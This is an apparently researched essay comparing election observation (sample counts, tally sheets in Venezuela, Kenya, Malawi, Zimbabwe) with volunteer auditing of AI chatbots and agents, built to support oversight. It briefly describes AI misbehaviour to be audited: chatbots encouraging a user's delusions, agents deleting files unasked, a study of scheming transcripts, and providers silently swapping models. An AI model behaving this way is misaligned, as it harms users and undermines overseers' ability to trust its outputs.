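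Kappa also depends on how common the harm is. If both raters had called 40 transcripts harmful and 45 harmless, with 15 disputes as before, they would still have agreed on 85%, but kappa would have been about 0.70. Organisers who test volunteers on a practice set with many harmful transcripts may therefore get a misleadingly high kappa. Kappa measures only agreement, so two raters who share a misconception can still score 1.

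### What untrained people find, with and without AI help

In two studies from 2026, members of the public, or people much like them, examined generative AI. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students at an American university to provoke failures in a shopping chatbot, such as unsafe recommendations or invented product features. Most had never done this before. After a short demonstration, each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help, and about half had the help first. The AI tools suggested questions, flagged possible failures in the chatbot's answers and drafted the reports.

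On average, 4.0% of a student's attempts to find a failure succeeded without AI tools, and 14.2% succeeded with them. But the students decided what counted as a failure, and nobody checked independently. The tools may have helped them ask better questions, or may have made them more willing to call an answer a failure. The second explanation is plausible because students rated 43% of answers as high or critical in severity when they had the tools, against 14% when they didn't. To settle this, Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the answers without knowing which condition each came from.

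Thirty-five of the 71 students found nothing in either session. Students averaged only three or four attempts without help and four or five with it. At such low success rates, many would have found nothing through bad luck alone, so the result doesn't mean they were poor testers.

The AI help seems to have weakened the students' own judgement. The tool flagged 275 of 310 answers, and some students complained that it reported too much. Yet students recorded the same type of failure as the tool on 96% of the flagged answers, and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. Any volunteer network faces this danger, because volunteers who all copy one AI tool will agree with each other and so have a high kappa. Organisers could reduce the risk by having volunteers record their own answer before they see the tool's.

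A large network may also gain less from AI suggestions than one person does. The average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack with suggestions and 2.5 without. But the 71 students between them tried every kind both with and without suggestions, and six said the suggestions had narrowed their ideas.

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, studied a more difficult judgement. They had a language model play people of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations, and collected 506 cases in which its behaviour differed between groups. They showed 500 American adults pairs drawn from 306 of these cases and asked which case in each pair deserved review more. The participants made 8,010 choices.

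When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the equivalent of kappa is about 0.06. Yet when the researchers combined all the choices, 70 cases were clearly higher or lower in priority, whereas random choices would have produced about 17. Combining many weak judgements therefore gave some information that no single judgement could.

Combining judgements doesn't remove a prejudice that many people share, just as a bigger sample doesn't correct for polling stations that were left out. In one case, when a stranger tries the door handle, 16 of 20 female characters set off a siren, compared with 3 of 20 male characters. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another found it realistic. Alexander and colleagues conclude that crowd rankings should guide further investigation but not decide what is harmful. They also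 want auditors to include people from the groups concerned and to record dissenting views.

The low agreement is partly because "which deserves review more?" is a matter of opinion. When two of the researchers sorted the model's choices into set categories, such as digital or analogue, they agreed 83.8% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance, and the researchers knew the material well, but it fits what election observers have learned about narrow questions. Neither study compared trained volunteers with untrained ones, so they don't show how much a day of training would help.

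### Which AI harms fit on a checklist

Volunteers can record what a chatbot or agent did more reliably than they can judge how harmful it was. For many harms, organisers can separate the two tasks.

| Harm | A question for volunteers | What needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | Did the chatbot give a dose? Which drug, how much and how often? | Whether that dose is dangerous for this patient |
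| Unwanted deletion | Did the agent delete a file that the user had not asked it to delete? | Usually nothing, unless the cause is in dispute |
| False voting information | Which registration deadline did the chatbot give? | The correct answer, prepared in advance |
| Encouraging a delusion | When the user said the neighbours were listening, did the chatbot agree, disagree or do neither? | Whether the conversation made the person's condition worse |
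| Bias | Did the recommendation change when only the customer's name changed? | Whether the difference persists over many trials and is unfair |

Experts can do much of their work before the volunteers start. A pharmacist can write down the maximum safe dose of 50 common drugs, and volunteers can then check the AI system's answers against the list. The pharmacist needs to see only unusual cases, such as those involving a child or a patient with kidney disease.

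Volunteers reading transcripts can also answer some questions that would be too hard in a polling station. An observer there may not notice that an official forgot to check somebody's identity, but a volunteer can search a transcript for any advice to see a doctor and reread it if unsure.

A checklist works poorly for harm that builds up slowly. Over months of conversation, a chatbot may discourage a lonely user from forming friendships without any single message looking alarming. Volunteers can count the messages that advise against seeing a friend, but a clinician would need to read long stretches of the conversation to judge their effect, and clinicians may disagree with one another. If a volunteer finds something urgent, such as instructions for suicide, they should use a separate incident form to send the whole transcript to an expert immediately.

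## Checking that an observer's report is true

Even a trained observer with a clear form can send in a wrong number, because the observer must copy a dozen or more figures from a sheet into a phone at the end of a long day. The organisers then have a few hours to find the mistakes in perhaps 1,500 such reports. Most of their checks detect accidental errors well but often miss lies. To prove a disputed figure to people who distrust the observer, the organisers need a record that others can examine for themselves.

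### One report in the data centre

Observers using the sample form in Brothers and colleagues' handbook send six coded text messages during the day. For example, "BG3" means the station was not ready for its first voter until after 8:20. The first message, at 7:15, includes the station's official number, and the software compares it with the station assigned to that phone. A mismatch means the observer has mistyped the number or gone to the wrong place, and there is still time to correct either mistake. The check does not detect an observer who sends the right number from home.

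The software also checks that each report has arrived and that no answer is missing. It can send an automatic reminder, and if that fails, a clerk phones the observer. These steps help keep the completion rate up, but they don't check whether the answers are true.

A logical check looks for answers that can't all be true, such as 100 registered voters in the morning and 120 people voting by the evening. The observer may have mistyped either number, or someone may have stuffed the ballot box, and the check can't show which. If the observer types 90 voters instead of 80, the check misses the error because both are below 100. Analysts can also check that the candidates' votes add up to the number of valid ballots. That catches one wrong digit, but not two candidates' totals that were swapped.

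Analysts then plot every station's turnout on a chart. In the handbook's example, which has about 500 stations, one is above 100%, two are at exactly 100% and several are near 5%. The chart makes these outliers easy to spot, but it doesn't reveal a wrong figure close to the average. An odd figure may also be correct. Kenya's lopsided station results in 2013 were accurate, and changing them would have ruined the estimate.

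A clerk therefore calls the observer back and asks for the figure again. This clears up typing errors and misunderstood questions. But observers who misread the results sheet, or who are lying, can repeat what they sent. And if the clerk asks "You meant 20, didn't you?", an observer too tired to check may say yes.

More and more groups ask observers to photograph the signed results sheet, so that clerks can check the figures without relying on the observer. This may also deter officials from altering the sheet. Brothers and colleagues find photographs especially helpful when there are more than 15 candidates. But a photograph can't show whether the counted ballots were genuine, and an untidy sheet is weak evidence of fraud. NDI and several academics used image-recognition software to look for problems such as missing stamps and signatures on about 30,000 results sheets from Kenya's 2013 election.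 The problems followed no overall regional or political pattern and did not favour any candidate.

The last check compares the observer's report with the official figure for each station, once the authorities publish it. This comparison reveals any change made after the results sheet left the station, as in Zambia in 2026, but not a count that was already false. Analysts may still notice a strange pattern in false counts. In Azerbaijan in 2020, a citizen group found a district where the ruling party's candidate had exactly 86% of the vote at every station.

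### Venezuela's tally sheets

Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 shows how much a good official record can prove. President Nicolás Maduro ran against Edmundo González, who became the main opposition candidate after the authorities refused to register the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado.

Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, describes how Venezuela's approximately 30,000 voting machines work. After each vote, the machine prints a paper slip, which the voter checks and puts in a box. When voting ends, the machine prints a tally sheet with each candidate's total, and the parties' witnesses have a right to a copy. Staff then open some of the boxes and count the slips by hand.

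Just after midnight, the National Electoral Council declared that Maduro had won by 51.2% to 44.2%, with 80% of the votes counted. It published no results for individual polling stations.

A sample count by AltaVista, a civil-society project, gave a very different result. It estimated that González had 66.1% of the vote and Maduro 31.4%, with a margin of error of 0.5 points. Figueiredo, Gomez Duarte and colleagues, one of whom used a pseudonym because of the danger, designed the count and describe it in *Estimating Vote Counts with Limited Electoral Integrity* (2024). They sorted polling stations into seven groups, from most pro-opposition to most pro-government, and selected roughly every twentieth station, 1,500 in all. They registered the list in advance so nobody could accuse them of choosing convenient stations afterwards.

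That margin was too small, because AltaVista had verified reports from only 997 places. To make up for the missing third, it gave extra weight to reports from stations in the same group as the missing ones. Brothers and colleagues advise against this kind of guesswork. But the missing reports are very unlikely to have changed the winner. If the missing stations were about as large as the others, Maduro would have needed about 83% of the vote there to tie. Even in the most pro-government of the seven groups, he had only 48.7%.

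The opposition had expected the council to withhold or invent results, so it had organised hundreds of thousands of volunteers to collect the tally sheets. Witnesses photographed the QR code on each sheet, sent the photo through an app, and took the sheet to a local office for scanning. By 1 August the campaign had published sheets from 24,532 stations, or 81.7% of the total. Those sheets recorded 7.16 million votes for González and 3.24 million for Maduro.

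The missing sheets were probably not a random selection, since officials had refused copies to some witnesses. Similar gaps had left room for doubt about the winner in the Philippines in 1986. The Carter Center, an American organisation that the council had invited to observe, explains in *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) why the missing sheets could not have changed the winner in Venezuela. González led by 3.92 million votes, and the missing stations had only 3.58 million registered voters, so he would still have won by about 338,000 if every one of them had voted for Maduro.

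### Could the opposition have forged them?

Each sheet is on the council's security paper and is signed by polling staff and party witnesses. It also has a digital signature and a hash, a code calculated from the contents that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit. The Carter Center examined original sheets and found all these features. The published photographs varied in quality and in the data that cameras attach to them, as one would expect from thousands of people using their own phones.

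AP (2024) decoded the QR codes on sheets from 79% of the voting machines and counted 6.89 million votes for González. The Carter Center compared 100 randomly chosen sheets with the campaign's spreadsheet and found no discrepancies. This means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of the spreadsheet's entries were wrong.

However, AltaVista and the campaign both relied on printouts from the same machines. If someone had rigged the machines to print false totals, the two counts would have agreed and both been wrong. Hand counts of paper slips guard against this. Under the rules, staff choose about 55% of the boxes on the spot and count the slips inside in front of the witnesses. A journalist who has long covered Venezuelan elections told Kronick that the real share was probably nearer 30%, which is still thousands of boxes.

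The campaign had not systematically collected the hand-count forms. When Kronick asked for them, witnesses found several dozen photographs, and every legible one matched its tally sheet. The council held the official forms, and Maduro's witnesses were entitled to their own copies of the tally sheets. A successful forgery would therefore have required rigged machines and the silence of thousands of government supporters who had the proof. People could accept the evidence without trusting the opposition's witnesses, who openly wanted González to win.

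### The authorities' reply

The council blamed a cyberattack for its failure to publish station results. The Carter Center found this unconvincing because the council could have given the parties the data on a flash drive. The council also cancelled three audits without explanation. One would have compared the memories of a random sample of voting machines with the central results and the paper slips.

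*Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024), by the Colombian observer group MOE, reports that on 2 August the council raised Maduro's share to 51.95% and gave González 5,326,104 votes. That was 1.8 million fewer than González had on the published tally sheets alone. The council again gave no figures for individual polling stations. It had published such figures after a 2017 election for governor of Bolívar state, and witnesses' tally sheets had shown that the council's figures were false.

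The government called the opposition's sheets forgeries, and Maduro asked the Supreme Court to confirm the result. The court examined material from the council without publishing a method or admitting the opposition's representatives. It ruled in Maduro's favour on 22 August. By then the authorities had arrested more than 1,500 people. González fled to Spain in September.

Maduro controlled the courts, the army and the council, and stayed in power. The United States overthrew him more than a year later, according to La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026). González still did not take office. MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, promised elections but set no date. The tally sheets had established who won, but no institution inside the country was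 both willing and able to act on them.

### What could serve as a tally sheet for AI

The Venezuelan sheets were strong evidence because an official machine printed them on the spot, rival parties could take copies, and any alteration would have left traces. Someone who reports a harmful answer from a chatbot usually has weaker evidence.

| Record | How someone could falsify it | What it may leave out |
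|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Change the words in the browser first, or edit the image | Everything outside the picture, including earlier messages |
| Share link, a page on the provider's website that displays a conversation | Hard to do without access to the provider's systems | Hidden instructions, stored memory and discarded answers |
| Provider's log | Only the provider, or someone who broke into its systems, could alter it | Little, but the provider decides who sees it and how long to keep it |

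*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of transcripts posted on X, says that share links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is largely right about the words on the page, as long as the reader checks that the page is on the provider's website, but authentic words can still mislead.

Suppose a shared link shows a user writing that the neighbours are listening through the wall, and the chatbot agreeing. The user may have added a standing instruction in the settings, such as "I'm rehearsing a play, so go along with whatever I say about my neighbours," or coached the chatbot in an earlier conversation that it stored in memory. The user could also have asked for new answers repeatedly and shared only the worst one. If the chatbot gives a bad answer 1% of the time, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

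Missing context can also make a true report look false. After weeks of conversation with a deluded person, a chatbot may have stored notes that make it more likely to agree with them. A volunteer who sends the same message from a new account may get a sensible answer and wrongly conclude that the report was a hoax.

Organisers could use call-backs, as election observers do. A volunteer would video-call the person who sent the report and ask them to open the chatbot's settings, show any instructions and stored memories, and scroll through the whole conversation. This would clear up many misunderstandings, although a hoaxer could delete the instructions beforehand.

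Reports about agents that work on a user's computer are harder to check, because there may be no share link. The user may have only a screenshot or a text file, and both are easy to edit. But an agent's actions often leave other evidence. If the agent deleted a folder, a backup may still contain the files, and the computer may have recorded when they disappeared.

The provider's log could settle most of these disputes, since it can include the instructions and the exact version of the model. But like Venezuela's electoral council, a provider accused of causing harm holds the decisive record and may refuse to release it.

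The provider could issue a digitally signed receipt with each conversation, containing the messages, the time, the model version and a hash of any hidden instructions. The user would keep a copy, and anyone could check that nobody had altered it. The hash would keep the instructions private, but if the provider later disclosed them, outsiders could check that they were the original ones. The receipt would still not show how many other answers the user had discarded.

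### When a rerun gives a different answer

Volunteers can also send the same prompt again to see whether the harmful answer comes back. If it does, the report is more believable, because the system can behave this way. They learn much less if it doesn't, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* each time, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent reruns is

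(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of not seeing it in 20 reruns. Suppose a volunteer thinks a report of this behaviour is equally likely to be true or invented, and that if it is invented, the behaviour never occurs. After 20 reruns without the behaviour, the chance that the report is true has fallen only from 50% to about 26%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the volunteer needs 59 reruns if it occurs 5% of the time and 299 if it occurs 1% of the time.

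These figures hold only if the conditions match those of the original conversation. Volunteers should rerun the prompt soon, before an update, with the same settings and all the earlier messages. They should start a new conversation for each attempt, because a chatbot's first answer can influence its next one. They also need to keep every answer and report how many were harmful, such as "3 harmful answers in 60 attempts".

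### Checking which model is answering

A rerun may also fail to reproduce the reported behavior because a different model is answering. A provider can update a model without changing its name, or save money by running a compressed version that stores its numbers less precisely. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because they see only the answers, which vary even when the model stays the same.

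*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether a service is running the same model as a trusted copy. The tester sends the same prompts many times to both and measures how similar the answers are. If the models are the same, the service's answers should resemble the trusted copy's as closely as they resemble each other. To judge whether a difference is more than chance, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two sets many times, and see how often a random split produces a difference at least as large.

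With an average of only ten answers per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various kinds of altered models. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. At 11 of them, the answers differed detectably from those of the versions Meta had released. Volunteers who used two of these services might therefore have got different results under the same model name. The differences don't prove cheating, since a provider may have had a legitimate reason to modify the model.

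*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on text are less reliable when the change is subtle or when the provider substitutes another model for only some requests. Tests work better when they can use the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, but many services don't reveal these probabilities.

Volunteers can't get a trusted copy of a model whose developer keeps it private, but they can save a large set of answers to fixed prompts and repeat the prompts whenever they investigate a report. If the new answers clearly differed from the saved ones, volunteers would know that something in the system had changed, but not whether it was the model, its hidden instructions or some other part of the product.

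## What observers have caught and missed in real elections

What observers can catch depends mainly on when and where the cheating happens. A sample count is best at catching totals falsified after polling stations announce their results. To catch officials stuffing a ballot box, someone in the room has to notice it. Manipulation before election day, or on the way to the polling station, may leave no sign in the ballot boxes or results sheets.

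### False adding-up

In these four elections, a sample count contradicted the authorities or put pressure on them.

| Election | Sample count | Official result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru 2000 | President Alberto Fujimori short of the 50% he needed to avoid a runoff | 49.9% for Fujimori, after a delay | The authorities called a runoff. Fujimori's opponent withdrew, and Fujimori won but fell from power that November |
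| Georgia 2003 | The opposition first | The ruling party first | Mass protests brought down the president |
| Venezuela 2024 | 66.1% for González | 44.2% for González | Maduro stayed in power |
| Zambia 2026 | 54.3–57.7% for Hichilema | 60.5% for Hichilema | Observers asked for the results of every station |

Brothers and colleagues credit a count by the Peruvian citizen group Transparencia with building the pressure that led to the runoff. But Fujimori's official share was only about a tenth of a point below the 50% threshold. If that figure was right, even a sample with a half-point margin of error could not have reliably shown which side of the threshold he was on. A count is much more convincing when the gap is large, as it was in Venezuela.

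More often, sample counts agree with the official result. In Bulgaria in 1990, the opposition was sure it could lose only through fraud, and tension rose at a large rally in the capital when the Socialists came out ahead. A count by a group the opposition trusted also had the Socialists ahead, and the demonstrators went home. In Indonesia in 1999, the official system for adding up results almost collapsed, and for several weeks a sample count provided the only credible figures.

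Outsiders could not check how officials added up the results of Kenya's December 2007 election. According to *Triggers of Election Violence in Sub-Saharan Africa*, officials entered constituency results that arrived by phone or fax without properly checking them against the signed forms. Some presidential results differed from those first announced in the constituencies. The electoral commission kept the main network of Kenyan observers out of the tallying, so they could not help settle the dispute. Its chairman declared Mwai Kibaki the winner before the tally was complete, and more than 1,000 people died in the violence that followed. Old political and ethnic conflicts were behind much of the violence, but the secretive count made it worse.

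### Cheating inside the station

Suppose two candidates have equal support and 400 people vote at each station. At one station in 20, officials add 200 false ballots for the first candidate, raising that candidate's national share to 51.2%. A sample count will also show about 51.2%, so the official result will look sound.

The observers may still see the stuffing themselves. In a sample of 1,500 stations, it would happen at about 75. If every observer there notices and reports it, the group can say that officials stuffed boxes at 5% of stations, with a margin of error of 1.1 points. If only half of them notice, the estimate will be 2.5%, and the data won't show that it is too low.

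Officials may also refrain from stuffing ballot boxes while an observer is in the room. The sampled stations would then show a tie while the official result showed 51.2%, and the stuffing elsewhere would look like fraud in adding up the votes. This could explain the extra votes in Zambia's Mongu Central in 2026, when the sampled stations showed nothing wrong.

Sometimes people prevent observers from watching at all. During seven days of voting in Sudan in 2010, observers from one domestic network reported 194 incidents of intimidation, harassment or violence, according to *Triggers of Election Violence in Sub-Saharan Africa*. In one county, party supporters brought guns into a polling station and tried to steal the ballot boxes. The authorities arrested 21 observers, and the network also recorded 70 cases in which someone kept observers out or made them leave. The reports missing from those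 stations could be the most important.

### Zimbabwe's missing voters

In Zimbabwe in 2013, the worst problems began with the voter register. The Zimbabwe Election Support Network (ZESN) had chosen not to estimate the result. It placed more than 700 of its 7,000 observers at a random sample of polling stations.

ZESN's *2013 Harmonised Elections Preliminary Statement* (2013) compares the number of names on the June voter register with the number of eligible adults estimated from the census. The register had 99.97% of the expected names in rural areas but only 67.94% in urban areas, where the opposition was strong. The urban shortfall was about 760,000 people. The law required the authorities to release the final register in electronic form before the vote, but they did not, so ZESN could not check whether they had corrected it.

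Observers recorded few problems on their election-day forms. At 100% of stations, officials showed that the ballot box was empty and checked names against the register. At 98%, voters could mark their ballots in secret and observers saw no intimidation. At 97%, officials posted the results outside.

The form also had a question about people who left without voting. Observers reported that officials turned away 25 or more people at 82% of urban stations, compared with 38% or 39% of rural ones (the statement gives both figures). Even if fewer than 200 of the sampled stations were urban, the margin of error for the urban figure would be about six points, so chance cannot explain a 43-point gap.

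These figures don't fully support ZESN's claim that the authorities had disenfranchised up to a million urban voters. Some of the people turned away had come to the wrong ward, and the published figures don't show how many had a right to vote. The rural register was also suspiciously complete and probably included people who had died or moved, which would mean that some living rural residents were missing too.

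ZESN did not show that the wrong candidate had won. President Robert Mugabe officially beat Morgan Tsvangirai by 61% to 34%, or nearly 940,000 votes. Tsvangirai would still have lost if all 760,000 missing people had voted for him and nothing else had changed. But the state media were heavily biased and ZESN also reported intimidation in the countryside, so nobody can know how a fair election would have ended. A sample count would probably have come close to Mugabe's 61%, and the headlines would have been about that result.

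Mugabe stayed in office. The head of the African Union's observer mission called the election credible, although ZESN had publicly asked the mission to consider the problems before election day.

### Kenya in 2017

In Kenya's presidential election of 8 August 2017, a well-run sample count supported a result that the country's highest court then annulled. President Uhuru Kenyatta was running against Raila Odinga. The Elections Observation Group (ELOG), a network of Kenyan citizen observers, sent about 1,700 people to a random sample of the 40,883 polling stations, and 98.9% of them reported. The Standard's *ELOG releases parallel presidential results* gives ELOG's estimates as 54.0% for Kenyatta and 44.9% for Odinga, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. The official figures were 54.3% and 44.7%.

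On 1 September the Supreme Court of Kenya annulled the election by four votes to two. The judges' objections were mostly about what happened to the results after they left the polling stations. The court did not find that Odinga had won, and it found no evidence of misconduct by Kenyatta.

Officials at each polling station record the result on form 34A. Constituency officials add these results up on form 34B, and the national chairman adds up the constituency totals on form 34C. The law also required the commission to send every station's result electronically to the national centre on the prescribed form, and to publish the forms online.

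The commission declared Kenyatta the winner on 11 August, using the constituency forms. Three days later, its chief executive admitted that it could not yet supply all the station forms. The next day, the commission said it still lacked authentic forms from 5,015 stations, which the court took to represent up to 3.5 million votes. Kenyatta's lead was 1.4 million. The Kenyan civil-society coalition KYSY (2017) complained that results had appeared online on the first evening without the forms to support them.

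The court had ordered the commission to open its computer records. Experts appointed by the judges reported that the commission handed over server logs on a hard disk and refused to say where they came from. It let the parties view the scanned forms only two hours before the hearing was due to end, and did not let them make copies. The judges decided that because the commission held the records, it had to prove that it had obeyed the law, and that it had not proved this.

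The paper forms had problems too. Of the 291 constituency forms, 56 had no watermark, 31 had no serial number, and five lacked the returning officer's signature. The commission produced only a certified copy of the national form and did not explain where the original was. The court's registrar supervised a check of 4,299 station forms, which found photocopies and unsigned forms. The judges concluded that such faults were widespread, although the station forms came from only five of Kenya's 47 counties and may not have been typical.

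Under Kenyan law, a court may annul an election if officials substantially broke the principles of the constitution, or if irregularities affected the result. The judges put great weight on the word "or". They could not determine how many votes the faults had affected, but decided that they did not need to. They held that an election must be verifiable, and refused to uphold this one, "the results notwithstanding", because it was not verifiable.

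Ndungu (2017), one of the dissenting judges in *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*, thought this unfair to the voters. In her view, officials had not made the mistakes deliberately, and voters who had no part in them should not lose their choice.

### Was the Kenyan count wrong?

ELOG's count was probably right about the totals. Its observers had recorded the results at the stations, so its sample did not depend on the commission's missing forms. A random sample of 1,700 stations should include about 200 of the 5,015 whose forms were missing. If Kenyatta and Odinga had really tied, and someone had invented Kenyatta's lead while adding up the results, his official share would have been more than four points above ELOG's estimate, instead of 0.3 points.

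Other evidence supports the same conclusion. An analyst writing in The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, added up the constituency forms and got almost exactly the announced result. Odinga received 6.8 million votes, while candidates for governor from his coalition and its allies received a total of 5.7 million. Anyone who had rigged the presidential race against Odinga would therefore have had to rig the other races even more heavily.

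Odinga's side argued that a computer formula must have produced the results, because Kenyatta's lead stayed at about 11 points throughout the live count. This is weak evidence, because genuine results can also show a steady lead. If stations report in roughly random order, the first 10,000 make up a very large sample, and each candidate's share should already be within a point of its final value. Stations don't report in a perfectly random order, so some drift would be normal.

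ELOG's count could not rule out cheating inside the stations, because its estimate would have included the resulting votes. The analyst noticed turnout above 85% in 35 constituencies, mostly in strongholds of one side or the other, and took this as a sign of some forced voting or ballot stuffing.

ELOG had checked whether the announced total matched the results at the stations, while the court asked whether the commission had followed the law and could prove its result to others. ELOG's observers could not have answered the court's question from a polling station, because they did not see what happened to the forms afterwards.

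However, ELOG's public statements went further than its count. According to Reuters' *Kenya poll monitors back official election result*, it said it had found no evidence that the election was manipulated or inaccurate. Many people would take this as approval of the whole process. ELOG was more careful elsewhere, calling on the commission to publish every station's results and telling anyone with a complaint to go to court. The judges later asked whether an observer who had approved the election after watching the voting would still approve it after learning about the forms.

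The second election, in October, did little to settle the dispute. Odinga's coalition boycotted it, and some people attacked election staff and citizen observers. Turnout was about half what it had been in August, and Kenyatta officially won 98.27% of the vote, according to the European Union's observer mission, EU EOM (2017). But the mission also wrote in its final report that the ruling seemed to improve the handling of the results.

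In 2022, ELOG (2022) sampled 1,000 stations. The official winner, William Ruto, had 50.5% of the vote, so a sample that size could not confirm that he had passed the 50% he needed. Odinga went to court again, but this time the court upheld the result, after a recount matched the official tally and some of the challengers' evidence turned out to be forged, according to Nation's *Judges*.

### Malawi in 2019

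A court also annulled Malawi's May 2019 presidential election after a sample count by the Malawi Electoral Support Network had agreed with the official result. The network's estimates appear in Africommons' *Malawi PVT released by MESN*.

| Candidate | Sample range | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Mutharika, the president | 36.4–40.8% | 38.6% |
| Lazarus Chakwera | 32.8–37.4% | 35.4% |
| Saulos Chilima | 18.8–21.4% | 20.2% |

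All three official figures are close to the middle of their ranges. But the ranges for Mutharika and Chakwera overlap, and a tie at 37% would have fitted both. Moving about 80,000 votes, or 1.6% of the total, from Chakwera to Mutharika would have been enough to turn a tie into Mutharika's official lead, and the sample could easily have missed this. The sample was good evidence against very large-scale fraud, but it did not establish who had come first.

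Chilima and Chakwera asked the High Court to annul the result, and in February 2020 it did. The judges found that officials had altered results sheets, in many cases with correction fluid, and had accepted duplicates in place of originals. Some sheets lacked the required signatures. The judges considered these faults so widespread and serious that nobody could trust the result. The Supreme Court of Appeal agreed in May.

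Result sheets can be altered even when a sample count is accurate. Some officials may have been correcting honest mistakes, and false changes in favour of different candidates may have partly cancelled out. A national estimate can reveal only the net effect of the false changes. The observers could have learned more from a station-by-station comparison with the official sheets, like the one in Zambia in 2026.

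The judges also ruled that the winner needed more than half the vote, although Malawi had until then elected whoever got the most votes. The top of Mutharika's range in the sample was 40.8%, so he had clearly fallen short of a majority.

International observers had given their first verdict long before any of this came out. EU EOM's *Preliminary Statement* (2019), published two days after the vote, describes the elections in its headline as "well-managed, inclusive, transparent and competitive", though it also mentions an unlevel playing field. Just below the headline, it correctly warns that officials had not finished adding up the results, but the praise was easier to quote.

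In the new election in June 2020, Chakwera ran with Chilima as his deputy and won about 59% of the vote. The two men's shares in 2019 had already added up to 55.6%, so the 2020 result does not show that the 2019 count was wrong.

### A record with few failures in it

Most accounts of sample counts come from people who run them or help run them. Brothers and colleagues work for NDI, which has promoted the method since the 1980s. Their total of nearly 170 elections in more than 50 countries is NDI's own figure. *Triggers of Election Violence in Sub-Saharan Africa*, which relies on earlier NDI material, gives a total of 180 counts in 46 countries. The cumulative number of counts cannot fall, so NDI must have changed what it includes.

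Neither total measures accuracy. To find out how often sample counts miss fraud, a researcher would need the estimate and official result for every count, along with independent evidence of what really happened. That evidence is hardest to get where fraud succeeded. If someone changes a result by less than the margin of error and nobody finds out, the count will be recorded as a success.

The worst elections are also likely to be missing from the published counts. Governments that plan to cheat can keep observers out. Before Ethiopia's 2005 election, for example, the authorities banned most of the civil-society groups that wanted to observe, and the courts lifted the ban too late for the groups to plan properly. Other groups withhold their estimates because the voting was bad, as NDI recommends, or because too few reports arrived. As a result, the published counts make the method look better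 than it would if people tried it everywhere.

Observer groups could make the record more reliable by registering each count before election day, along with its sample size and questions. If a group later abandoned the count or didn't share the result, others would at least know about it.

Independent researchers have studied the overall verdicts of international missions more than sample counts. Political scientist Judith Kelley's *Election Observers and Their Biases* (2010) found that factors besides the quality of the election influenced these verdicts. Missions were more willing to condemn obvious cheating than subtler manipulation through laws and administration. They were gentler with countries that had close ties to their sponsors. They were also gentler after violent campaigns, perhaps because they feared that criticism would lead to more violence.

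Citizen groups have different sponsors and fears, so Kelley's findings may not apply to them in the same way. But these groups can be biased too. WFD warns that even very professional groups can become partisan where a government abuses human rights, and that this may affect how they present their results. A general verdict such as "credible" would be easier for a biased group to distort than an estimate that others can check against station results.

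### A clean sample of AI conversations

Suppose a provider lets volunteers read a random sample of 1,500 conversations with its chatbot. They fill in a form on whether the chatbot recommended more than the maximum safe dose of a drug, and they find no cases. This is good evidence that such answers are uncommon. But the volunteers don't know whether the chatbot encourages delusions, because nobody asked them to look for that. Similarly, if Zimbabwe's observers had used a form with only the routine questions, they would have reported a nearly perfect election day.

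The volunteers also need to know which conversations were missing from the list the provider sampled from. The list might cover the provider's own app but leave out products that other companies built on the same model. ZESN found the gap in the voter register by comparing it with the census. Volunteers could likewise compare the provider's list with an outside figure, such as the number of conversations those companies say their products handle.

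The Kenyan case is relevant when the provider publishes its own figure. If the provider reports that 0.3% of medical answers contain a dangerous error, and the volunteers get almost the same figure from their sample, they can say that the number is about right. They would need to examine the provider's records and its handling of complaints separately before saying that either is sound.

Volunteers should therefore limit their public statements to what their forms record. For example, they could say "We found no doses above the safe limit in 1,500 conversations from March", which others can check. If they instead say "We found no evidence that the chatbot is harmful", people will take it to cover harms that nobody looked for.

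## How behaviour changes when observers are present

An official who planned to stuff a ballot box may abandon the plan when an observer arrives, in which case the observer has deterred fraud. But if someone stuffs a box in the next village instead, the fraud has only moved, which researchers call displacement. In both cases, the observer records no fraud at the polling station they visited.

Ordinary observation data can't show how often either happens, because observers don't choose stations at random. Callen, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology*, point out that observers often go where they expect fraud. Those stations may then look worse than the rest even if the observers reduced fraud there. An evaluation published by USAID (2022), the American aid agency, found that Russia's ruling party, United Russia, had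 lower vote shares in the 2011 parliamentary election at stations where the observer group Golos was present. Unless Golos chose those stations at random, the party may simply have been less popular in neighbourhoods where Golos could find volunteers.

Random assignment removes this problem. If researchers draw lots to decide which stations get an observer, the two groups of stations should be alike on average before the observers arrive. Any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the observers.

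### Armenia and Moscow

In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), the political scientist Susan Hyde studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, which had widespread ballot stuffing. OSCE staff gave each pair of observers a list of polling stations to visit. The staff didn't use random numbers to choose the stations, but they knew almost nothing about how any station was likely to vote, so Hyde treats the lists as nearly random. In the first round, President Robert Kocharian averaged 54.2% at stations without observers and 48.3% at stations they visited. In the runoff two weeks later, the gap was only 2 points. Kocharian's runoff share was still about 4 points lower at stations that observers had visited only in the first round, perhaps because officials there expected another visit.

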